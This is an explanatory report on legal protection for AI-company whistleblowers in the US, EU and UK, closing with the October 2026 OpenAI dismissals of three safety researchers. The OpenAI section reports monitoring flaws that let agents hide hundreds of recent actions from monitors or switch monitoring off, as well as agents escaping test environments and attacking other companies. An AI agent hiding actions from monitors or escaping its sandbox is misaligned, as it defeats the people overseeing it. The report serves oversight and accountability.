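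No large AI company appears to have campaigned publicly against the bill, but a critic could object to its danger test and its breadth. The California Chamber of Commerce called the danger test in SB 53 subjective, and the federal test has no numerical threshold to make it less so. The bill is also very broad for one about AI, since it would count a retailer's hiring software breaking federal discrimination law as an "AI violation". A narrower bill could protect only staff of companies that develop advanced models, but that would leave out people like the nurse.

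Reports to Congress also put trade secrets at risk, but this is a weak reason to exclude Congress. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a developer would have no legal remedy if a senator read its secrets aloud. Since 2002, however, Sarbanes-Oxley has allowed employees of listed companies to report suspected fraud to any member, and a cautious employee can describe a danger without revealing technical details.

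### The bill's progress in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP), then chaired by Bill Cassidy. Grassley chaired a different committee, so he could not schedule a vote on it. Twenty-two groups wrote to Cassidy in support of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Grassley's office. But in June 2026, LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, still listed the May 2025 referral as the latest action.

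That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed an amendment that would add nearly the same protections to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

In late September, Grassley tried to pass the separate bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500. This procedure skips the usual debate and vote, but a single senator can stop it by objecting. The bill was still pending on 5 November, so the attempt had failed, but Legal 500 does not report who or what stopped it. Many other bills also failed to pass this way. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reports that senators from both parties blocked requests for unanimous consent in the last week before the election campaign.

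The AI bill that Senator Rand Paul blocked on 16 September was John Kennedy's proposal to require an emergency shutdown mechanism, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul objected that a broad technical mandate could reach search engines and medical software. That objection has little bearing on a ban on retaliation, so the block is not evidence that he was responsible for stopping one.

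Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Grassley or another sponsor would then have to reintroduce the whistleblower bill, and it would start again in committee. The defence bill was one last chance to enact the protections in December, but at the start of the month it was unclear whether the final version would include the amendment.

The next Congress may be more receptive to the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Bernie Sanders, an independent who wants Congress to act faster on AI, will probably chair the HELP Committee, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, so the bill would still need some Republican votes, and its Republican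 sponsors may matter more than the new majority.

### Other federal bills, and the risk to California's law

A general AI bill could also protect whistleblowers, but staff shouldn't assume it does. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Sayidali and colleagues report that the draft had its own whistleblower protections.

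The next month the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists its main features as audits of developers, licensed outside assessors and a power for the commerce secretary to suspend dangerous development. None of these protects an employee from dismissal. Whether the draft's whistleblower protections survived depends on the bill's wording, which Trahan was rewriting in November. If this bill or the American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) passes, an employee should check before relying on it that it expressly bans retaliation and that it covers her, the kind of concern she is raising and the person or body she plans to tell.

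These bills could also take protection away. Federal law can *preempt* state law, meaning that it overrides state rules on the same subject. The proposals differ in how much they would override:

- The June draft would have suspended state laws that specifically regulate AI model development for three years, as Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report.
- A Senate draft described in Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would have overridden state AI laws while letting the federal government block unsafe models.
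- A draft that Anthropic circulated to a few congressional offices in October would have preempted some state laws, including SB 53. After criticism, the head of its federal affairs team said the company would revise the preemption language and reconsider the risk thresholds.
- Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would preempt only state laws that are less strict.

If Congress preempted all of SB 53, the act's whistleblower chapter would also lose effect. That chapter is California's only protection for reporting an AI danger that breaks no law. Narrower wording might spare it. Under the June draft, an employee could have argued that a ban on retaliation regulates employment, not the development of models. Under Trahan's version, the chapter should survive if the federal act has no whistleblower protection. If the federal act does have such protection, a court might have to decide which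 law is stricter, which is hard if one protects reports about more dangers and the other protects reports to more recipients.

Section 1102.5 would probably survive all of these proposals, because it is not an AI law. But preemption would reduce the number of laws AI developers must follow, and so the violations their staff can report. A policy manager who learned that her company had ignored its safety framework could no longer report a violation of SB 53. She would have a violation to report only if Congress had replaced California's duty with a federal one.

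The AI Whistleblower Protection Act contains no preemption clause, so it would add to California's protections. It would not fully replace them, because the first kind of AI violation it defines covers only breaches of federal law. AIWI has asked Congress to include state AI laws. Without that change, an employee who reports a breach of SB 53 to a federal agency would have to show that the breach also involved a substantial and specific danger.

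In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 continues to protect covered employees unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

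## Reporting in the European Union and the United Kingdom

European Union law protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since 2 August 2026 it has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom left the EU before it had to adopt these protections. Its older law protects people who report danger as well as lawbreaking, but the UK has no AI regulator to receive their reports.

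### Whom the EU Directive protects

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that each member state must write into its own law. An employee who suffers retaliation therefore normally sues under national law. Koivula and Koch report in their guide to whistleblowing under the AI Act that every member state had adopted such a law by July 2025. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, had not confirmed that all these laws met the directive's standards. In 2024 it had found weaknesses in several of them, including their protection against retaliation.

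The Directive covers anyone who learns of a breach through work, including employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees and the staff of suppliers. Former staff and job applicants also qualify. The breach can be at another organisation the person deals with through work, so an outside evaluator can report a developer whose model she tests.

The EU Whistleblower Directive also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over the report, and the firm the reporter works for. Forbidden retaliation includes cancelling a contract for goods or services, so a developer could not lawfully end a testing firm's contract because one of the firm's testers had gone to a regulator. California's laws give the firm no comparable protection.

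The report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the areas the Directive lists, such as product safety, public health or data protection. An act that defeats the purpose of a rule counts as a breach even if it is technically lawful. The reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the Directive covers it, but she doesn't need proof. She can also report a breach that hasn't happened yet if it is very likely. The Directive doesn't override the rules on classified information or lawyers' confidentiality.

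A confidentiality agreement can't stop an employee from making a report that meets the conditions for protection, as long as she reasonably believes that revealing the information is necessary to expose the breach. The same test applies to trade secrets. She isn't liable for how she obtained the information unless obtaining it was a crime in itself, so an engineer who copies a relevant file that she was allowed to open has more legal protection than she would in the United States. No contract can waive these rights.

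### Choosing a channel, and going public

In the EU, companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel for reporting concerns. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and have an impartial person follow it up. Within three months of the acknowledgement, they must tell the person who made the report what they have done or plan to do. OpenAI's published procedure for AI safety concerns includes no such deadlines, but an OpenAI subsidiary in the EU with 50 or more workers would have to meet them.

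Governments must encourage people to report internally first if the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person reporting sees no risk of retaliation. But people can go straight to the authority their country has designated. The authority has the same deadlines as companies, except that it can take six months to give feedback in justified cases. Each country decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. People who report anonymously keep their protection if someone later identifies them.

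The Directive protects a person who goes public in any of these situations:

1. She has already reported to an authority, with or without telling her company first, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
2. She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
3. She has reasonable grounds to believe that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, or that reporting to it would expose her to retaliation. The authority might be colluding with the company, for instance, or someone might destroy the evidence.

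Under the Directive's text, a person who has reported only to her company must also report to an authority, unless she meets one of the other conditions. Koivula and Koch therefore describe the first condition too generously when they write that an earlier internal "or" external report is enough.

The second condition could matter a great deal for AI. Suppose a company is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model without the risk assessment that the AI Act requires. An employee could argue that the damage would be irreversible, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. But she should check her country's law before she calls a journalist, since Koivula and Koch warn that member states have implemented this part differently and often treat it as a last resort.

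### Article 87 and what changed on 2 August 2026

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make those reports. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* prints the full text, which is a single sentence.

Until August 2026, staff who reported a breach of the AI Act had to show that it also fell under an area the Directive covered, such as consumer protection or information security. The AI Whistleblower Initiative argued that the whole Act was a product safety law and so was already covered, but no court is known to have decided this. Staff can now rely on the Act itself. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports inadequate cybersecurity for a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. This is a report of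 a breach because Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for these models.

National law may not yet reflect this change. If a country's whistleblower statute lists the EU laws it covers and leaves out the AI Act, an employer could argue that the statute doesn't apply. The employee could answer that the AI Act is a regulation, which binds companies without any national legislation, and that a court should interpret the national statute consistently with it. She would probably have the better argument, but she might have to go to court to establish it.

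The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change Article 87. It amended no articles between Article 77 and Article 95. The updated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general application date.

The Omnibus affected what staff can report by postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, an employee whose company ignores those duties probably has no breach to report. The duties on general-purpose models, which matter more to most AI safety staff, have applied since August 2025.

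The Omnibus also affected where reports should go. It made the AI Office, a part of the Commission that already supervised general-purpose models, solely responsible for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. These probably include ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app. The office can inspect the company's premises in the EU and ask its staff for explanations. A national regulator that receives a report about one of these products will usually have to pass it to the office.

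### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page, it is for people with a professional connection to a company that the office supervises. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, notes that these people include contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. Anyone else can use a separate form, but it requires a name and contact details, according to the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* page.

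A whistleblower can write to the EU AI Office in any official EU language and attach documents. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, reportable breaches include those of the rules on prohibited practices, transparency, high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The office also invites information about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). This invitation covers more than the Directive does, so the office may welcome a report for which the law doesn't protect the whistleblower.

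She can stay anonymous and still answer questions through a secure inbox. AIWI says that three staff members receive all reports, and that the office needs the reporter's consent before it shares identifying information with third parties. She should still consider whether an attachment could identify her, for instance because only a few people had access to it.

Pingen sets out the timetable that the office then follows. The office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within 14 working days whether it is competent to handle the case. It gives feedback on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. If the case is outside its remit, it can refer the reporter to a national authority.

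The Commission does not appear to have published figures on how many people have used the tool or what came of their reports. Under the Directive, member states are asked to submit annual statistics on reports to national authorities, if they collect them centrally, but EU bodies are not. AIWI, which was not fully independent because it had advised on the tool's policies, considered the design promising but said it could not verify the protections in practice.

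Koivula and Koch, who wrote before the tool opened, expected people who report to a national authority to have the strongest protection. That view now seems too cautious for general-purpose models. Under Article 6 of the Directive, people who report to an EU body qualify for protection on the same conditions as those who report to a national authority, and the AI Office is the body that can act on reports about these models.

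### Three reports under EU law

The people in these examples are invented.

An engineer in Paris who works for the French subsidiary of an American developer learns that the company has poorly protected the weights of its newest model, which it sells in Europe, against theft. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market wherever they are based, so it applies to her employer's American parent. She can report to the AI Office, to a French authority or to her company, in any order. Koivula and Koch add that she would be covered even if her contract were under non-EU law, because she works in the EU. If she doesn't know which French authority to contact, the Défenseur des droits, an independent public body that supports whistleblowers, can direct her.

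Her colleague in San Francisco finds the same weakness and wants to tell the AI Office. He can use the tool, but AIWI says he won't have EU protection against retaliation. California's section 1102.5 would not clearly help either, since it covers breaches of American law, and SB 53 doesn't list a European authority as a recipient of reports. His greatest risk, which AIWI doesn't mention, may be that the company could sue him if he describes technical details of its security. The American immunity for trade secrets covers reports to officials in the United States, not in Brussels.

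AIWI suggests that he might gain protection by reporting separately to the SEC if the company misled its shareholders. If he thinks the weakness could lead to a catastrophe and his job includes managing such risks, reporting to California's Attorney General would be safer. He could still write to the AI Office anonymously, in general terms, and let the office demand the details from the company.

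In the last example, a tester in the EU learns that her company is running hacking agents in a badly sealed test environment, months before any release. She may have no breach to report, because the AI Act excludes research, testing and development until a model goes on the market (the clause is reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws). The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so she could argue that the Act applied once an agent reached the open internet, but the drafters were probably thinking of planned trials rather than escapes. Koivula and Koch also find it unclear whether the Directive covers risks that come only from a company's internal use of a model.

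An employee's protection may depend on the country she works in, because the EU Whistleblower Directive lets member states protect more kinds of reports than it requires. French law protects reports of a threat to the general interest, and Irish law protects reports that someone's health or safety is in danger. Neither law requires that a rule was broken. German law is mostly limited to reports of lawbreaking.

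The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may also help her. Kodama and Chen quote a promise by its signatories not to retaliate against "any person" who gives the competent authorities information about systemic risks from their models. The person must have learned the information through work for the company and have reasonable grounds to believe it. The information doesn't have to concern a breach, and the wording isn't limited to people in Europe, so the engineer in San Francisco could cite the promise too. But the companies made the promise to the EU, not to their staff, so an employee probably couldn't sue over it, although the AI Office could hold a breach of it against the company. Meta has not signed the code.

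### The Public Interest Disclosure Act

Britain's main whistleblower law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, protects employees and many other workers, including agency staff and some contractors. It generally leaves out people who run their own business, so an independent evaluator with several clients would probably not qualify.

The act protects only a *qualifying disclosure*. The worker must disclose information that she reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show at least one of the following has happened, is happening or is likely to happen:

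- a crime;
- a breach of a legal obligation;
- a miscarriage of justice;
- danger to any person's health or safety;
- damage to the environment;
- deliberate concealment of any of these.

The health and safety category is much broader than California's definition of catastrophic risk. It has no threshold of 50 people, and it is open to marketing employees as well as safety testers. However, the Court of Appeal held in *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018) that a disclosure needs enough specific factual content to be capable of showing one of the listed failures. "Our models are unsafe" would probably be too vague, while "the model gave working instructions for a toxin in six of ten trials" would probably be specific enough.

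The "likely" requirement is harder to meet for people who worry about improbable disasters. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about a breach of legal obligations, an appeal tribunal read "likely" as "probable". A researcher who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% can't call it probable. She could argue that the act's test is whether someone's safety is likely to be *endangered*, not whether anyone is likely to be hurt, and that a 5% chance of catastrophe is already a danger. This reading is sensible, but no court is known to have applied it to AI.

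The legal obligation can come from another country's law, so a worker in London can make a qualifying disclosure about a breach of the EU AI Act or of SB 53. A broken voluntary pledge is not enough on its own. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking an international safety pledge in how it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google said it was meeting its commitments. Even if the parliamentarians were right, an employee who reported the same thing would also have needed to show a danger or a breach of law.

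### Prescribed persons, and the missing AI regulator

A worker qualifies for the act's protection most easily by telling her employer or a lawyer. The next easiest way is to tell a *prescribed person*, an official or body that the government has listed for particular subjects. She must reasonably believe that her concern falls within those subjects and that what she says is substantially true. She doesn't have to tell her employer first.

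The list has no regulator for advanced AI because Britain doesn't have one. Existing regulators deal with AI within their own fields.

| Prescribed person | An AI concern it might take |
|---|---|
| Data protection regulator | A company trained a model on personal data unlawfully |
| Competition and Markets Authority | A company misled consumers about a chatbot |
| Financial Conduct Authority | A bank's AI system treats customers unfairly |
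| Health and Safety Executive | A company's work endangers its staff or, in some cases, the public |
| Member of the House of Commons | Any subject on another prescribed person's list |

A worker who fears that a model could help to make a biological weapon has no obvious prescribed person to report to. The Health and Safety Executive has the closest remit, since it deals with some dangers to the public from work activities, but it was set up to police factories and building sites. Reporting to an MP doesn't solve the problem, because an MP can receive a report only on a subject that another prescribed person covers. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has the right expertise, but it is not a regulator and doesn't appear to be on the list of prescribed persons.

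If no prescribed person fits, she can still tell someone else, but the conditions are stricter. She must believe that her information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must behave reasonably in all the circumstances. She must also meet one of these conditions:

- she has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing;
- she reasonably believes that her employer would retaliate if she told it or a prescribed person;
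- there is no prescribed person for the subject, and she reasonably believes that her employer would conceal or destroy the evidence if she told it.

She does not have to meet this last set of conditions if the failure is "exceptionally serious". A court would still ask whether her choice of recipient was reasonable, and would probably view a report to a government institute more favourably than one to a newspaper.

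### What this means for Google DeepMind's London staff

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so many of its safety staff depend on the British act. SB 53 probably doesn't protect them, and the EU Directive usually won't unless EU law governs their employment.

If a tester there told her manager that a model due for release gives expert help with a pathogen, and he decided to release it anyway, her report to him would almost certainly be protected. It would also meet the first condition for telling an outsider, so she would have a good case for protection if she then took the same facts to the AI Security Institute. If Google sells the model in Europe, she could make a similar case for reporting to the EU's AI Office, and could cite Google's promise under the code of practice. Google could not use a confidentiality clause to block a protected disclosure, because the act makes the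 clause void to that extent.

She would learn only afterwards, from an employment tribunal, whether she had acted "reasonably". An employee who writes to a prescribed person about a subject on its list doesn't face that question. The British act covers a wider range of concerns than SB 53, which is limited to a few dangers, but it doesn't specify as clearly whom she can tell.

Google could remove much of this uncertainty itself. If an employer's procedure authorises workers to report to an outside person or body, the act treats such a report as if the worker had made it to the employer. A policy that authorised reports to the AI Security Institute, or to an outside evaluator such as METR, would give staff who used it nearly the same protection as reporting to a manager. Without a published policy, outsiders can't tell whether Google DeepMind authorises such reports.

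### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

Parliament has changed the act only slightly. Under the Employment Rights Act 2025, reports of sexual harassment have expressly counted as qualifying disclosures since April 2026. This change helps staff at AI companies, like other workers, but adds no protection for those who report a dangerous model.

In June 2025 the UK government used an order, without a new act of Parliament, to add departments to the list of prescribed persons so that workers could report sanctions breaches to them. It could add the AI Security Institute in the same way, which would be a much smaller step than creating a regulator. The institute would need staff to handle reports, and companies that now voluntarily give it early access to their models might become more guarded. But a worker with evidence of a grave danger could report it to people who understood it.

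Broader proposals have made little progress. A private member's bill introduced in the House of Commons in 2025 would have created an Office of the Whistleblower to set standards and protect whistleblowers. In March 2025 Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced a bill to create an AI Authority, which could have been an obvious candidate for a prescribed person. Neither bill appears to have become law, and private members' bills rarely do without the government's support.

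## Talking to outside safety organisations: the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say it punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. Much of the dispute concerns messages to Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, and helped METR investigate the Hugging Face breach. Talking to outside researchers is a normal part of many safety jobs, but American whistleblower law gives these conversations little protection.

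### Why safety researchers talk to outsiders

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also can't show an outsider the risks that come from a company's procedures, such as gaps in how it monitors its agents. Apollo, which tests models for deception, would gain work if companies accepted this, but the breach supports the argument.

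OpenAI let METR and Redwood each send a researcher to examine its internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August 2026. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, they estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from GPT-5.5 and stronger models was eligible for monitoring. They also found a way for agents to hide hundreds of recent actions from the monitors, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR hasn't checked the fixes.

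Evaluators need to talk to staff as well as read documents, because they may not know which documents to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

### When a conversation becomes a leak

Suppose an engineer in California has a log of an AI agent escaping from its test environment. If her company has invited METR to investigate and told her to help, she can show METR the log. She relies on the company's permission, which may cover only certain people, subjects and channels. The company can also withdraw it.

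An employee who sends an internal log to a friend at another safety organisation without permission has leaked it, even if she wants to prevent a disaster and the friend tells nobody. She has probably broken her confidentiality agreement, and her company can usually dismiss her for it.

If she sends the log to California's Attorney General, she doesn't need permission, and SB 53 or section 1102.5 may protect her from retaliation.

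An authorised conversation can accidentally become a leak. While explaining the escape to METR, the engineer might describe the model's internal design, which her company wants to keep secret. She might also answer METR's questions from her own phone, and even if everything she wrote was permitted, the company could object that she used an unapproved app.

### The researchers and their outside contacts

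Before joining OpenAI, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter the three published after their dismissal. Apollo Research and the Institute both test other companies' models.

All three had also contributed to a 2025 paper on *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Researchers can read this text for signs that a model is planning something harmful. The paper argued that companies should preserve this ability, called monitorability.

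In the summer of 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal, staff at several AI companies discussed efforts to build models that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid this change. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. About two dozen staff could read the channel, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

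By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. He also says he removed company secrets from the version he gave Greenblatt.

Korbak dealt with outsiders mainly through METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The Wall Street Journal reports that people at OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and assigned Korbak to the team working with METR. METR then hired Greenblatt on contract to help analyse the agents' logs.

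Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had two days on site at first and six in total after further invitations. With so little time there, they presumably had to ask many questions by message. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. METR published its findings in late August.

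Wang is best known for promoting "pacing", the idea of slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety research can catch up. In July she signed a petition for the American government to do this. According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed it. OpenAI does not appear to have dismissed most of them, so signing the petition is unlikely to explain her dismissal by itself.

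### The leak investigation

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its reasoning visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told staff it was investigating a leak.

Security staff then called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see Balesni's Signal chats with Greenblatt. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

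Greenblatt, who has since joined METR's staff, denies giving The Information anything confidential. The three researchers also deny being its source, and say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. In its public statements, OpenAI accuses the researchers of mishandling sensitive information but does not say that any of them leaked the story.

### The letter of 8 October and OpenAI's reply

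The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory bodies, and published it on 8 October. They said they had acted within their jobs and the company's working norms. They wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". They also mentioned a rumour about a board-level memo that someone had shared, and said they had had no chance to answer it because OpenAI had never raised it with them.

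They made three recommendations:

1. OpenAI should keep its promise to bring outside evaluators into the company.
2. It should not make its models harder to monitor.
3. It should support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety organisations, and set out clearly how staff may work with them.

OpenAI's leaders had answered the letter before it became public. According to KJZZ, an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in a staff memo of 7 October and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." On 9 October OpenAI published a longer statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. In it, OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They also promised to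 remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

OpenAI told NPR that the researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It has not publicly described any of them in detail, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private. A company can have good reasons to withhold details, including employees' privacy and the risk of a defamation suit. But outsiders can't check an accusation this general, and other staff can't tell from it what they must avoid.

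OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations, but thezvi, a blogger who covers AI, points out that it would have said so whether or not it meant it. He suggests judging OpenAI by whether it gives staff clear and good rules on talking to people outside the company.

The researchers' claim about OpenAI's norms is also open to question. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. According to the Free Press Journal, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Staff therefore had some warning that the company might punish informal sharing. His dismissal doesn't show what the company's rules were in 2026, or that anyone broke them.

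### Phones and disappearing messages

In late October The Wall Street Journal reported that when security staff checked the phones, they found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited this as a reason for dismissing them. A company spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the sole reason for the dismissals.

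Korbak called disappearing messages "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. They do keep a thief who steals a phone from reading old conversations, but they also keep a company that has suffered a leak from reading them. OpenAI also had reason to want records of the Hugging Face investigation, because a company that expects a lawsuit must generally preserve relevant messages. California opened a formal investigation in September, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI doesn't appear to have cited the need to preserve records as a reason for the dismissals, though it would be a better reason than the use of Signal alone.

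Because messages were deleted, OpenAI can't easily prove that they contained secrets, and the researchers can't produce them to show that they were harmless. An automatic deletion setting is weak evidence of a leak, because people also use it for ordinary chats.

Balesni has suggested that the dismissals may have been neither justified nor retaliatory. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as partly hoping that the cause was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia". Dismissing the researchers for that reason would be unfair, but it might still be lawful under at-will employment.

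### The letter from House Democrats

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman. Constantin reports that they asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They sent 11 sets of questions in all and requested answers by 13 November.

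OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer, though it may have replied privately. Twenty members acting on their own can't force it to reply; a committee would have to issue a subpoena.

The letter described the three as "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had dismissed for sharing information with an outside safety group, but it did not establish that they were whistleblowers. The researchers say they shared nothing confidential, and OpenAI says it had reasons beyond the sharing of information.

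No lawsuit by any of the researchers had become public by early December, and no court or agency is known to have ruled on the dismissals.

### What each side says about each researcher

The table separates the researchers' accounts from OpenAI's replies and from facts that other people have reported.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | OpenAI's reply | What reporting or documents show | What is unknown |
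|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR and another outsider through "unsanctioned channels", including disappearing messages | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the sole reason | OpenAI had assigned him to work with METR | What he wrote on Signal, and what the rules said at the time |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations and used disappearing messages | The same as for Korbak | He had openly shared Greenblatt's proposal with senior colleagues on Slack | Whether OpenAI authorised what he sent Greenblatt |
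| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | It had no problem with the access itself | No public document settles her account | What OpenAI thinks she did wrong |

No dismissal letter, investigation report or Signal message from the case is public. The researchers say they were never told in writing what information they had mishandled. The evidence in the fourth column therefore comes from newspaper reporting, and it proves much less than either side claims.

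Wang's account should be the easiest to check. She says OpenAI gave her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year before her dismissal. According to the letter, the executive's messages appeared in her own inbox without a label, and when she opened a sensitive one, she reported it within minutes. OpenAI should hold dated records of both the request and the report. If they match her account, the company will have to explain what else she did, since it says the access wasn't the problem.

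### Whether the law protected them

Assuming Californian law governed the researchers' employment, a statute would protect them only if it covered them, the subject of their reports and the people they told.

The researchers probably count as covered employees under SB 53. Korbak and Balesni worked on detecting dangerous behaviour in models, and both took part in the Hugging Face investigation. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. OpenAI could argue that this work was too general, but that would be a narrow reading, and courts must interpret the act liberally.

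SB 53 and section 1102.5 of the Labor Code do not cover disclosures to METR or Redwood. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak only for what he told Greenblatt, probably neither law would help him, even if he had warned of a grave danger and revealed no secrets. The pending federal bill would not cover such disclosures either.

Section 1102.5 also bars an employer from punishing employees because it wrongly believes they made a protected report to a recipient the section covers, such as a government agency. An employer that punishes someone it wrongly suspects of leaking to a journalist doesn't violate that rule.

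The researchers have a better argument if OpenAI dismissed them for warnings they gave inside the company, which both laws can protect. Balesni says he took his proposal to a senior executive and a board member, who probably had enough authority. Korbak says he raised METR's limited access internally, but it isn't clear whom he told.

Their warnings are harder to fit into SB 53. A fear that future models may hide their reasoning is probably too general to meet the act's danger test, unless Balesni tied it to a particular model and a disaster on the required scale. Korbak's complaint about access was mainly about oversight. It would come closer to meeting the test if he had said that agents could attack other companies again unless METR examined a particular gap in the monitoring.

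To be protected by section 1102.5, they would need to have reported a suspected violation of law. Korbak might qualify if, for instance, he had told a manager that OpenAI's public account of the breach was misleading, but there is no public evidence that he did.

The names of the employees who warned executives before the breach are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the three was among them.

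### The facts that would decide it

A court would need to know what each researcher reported inside OpenAI, when, and to whom. An email to a manager describing a particular danger would be much better evidence than a general argument on Slack. It would also need to know whether the people who decided on the dismissals knew about the reports, because they could not have retaliated over reports they hadn't heard of.

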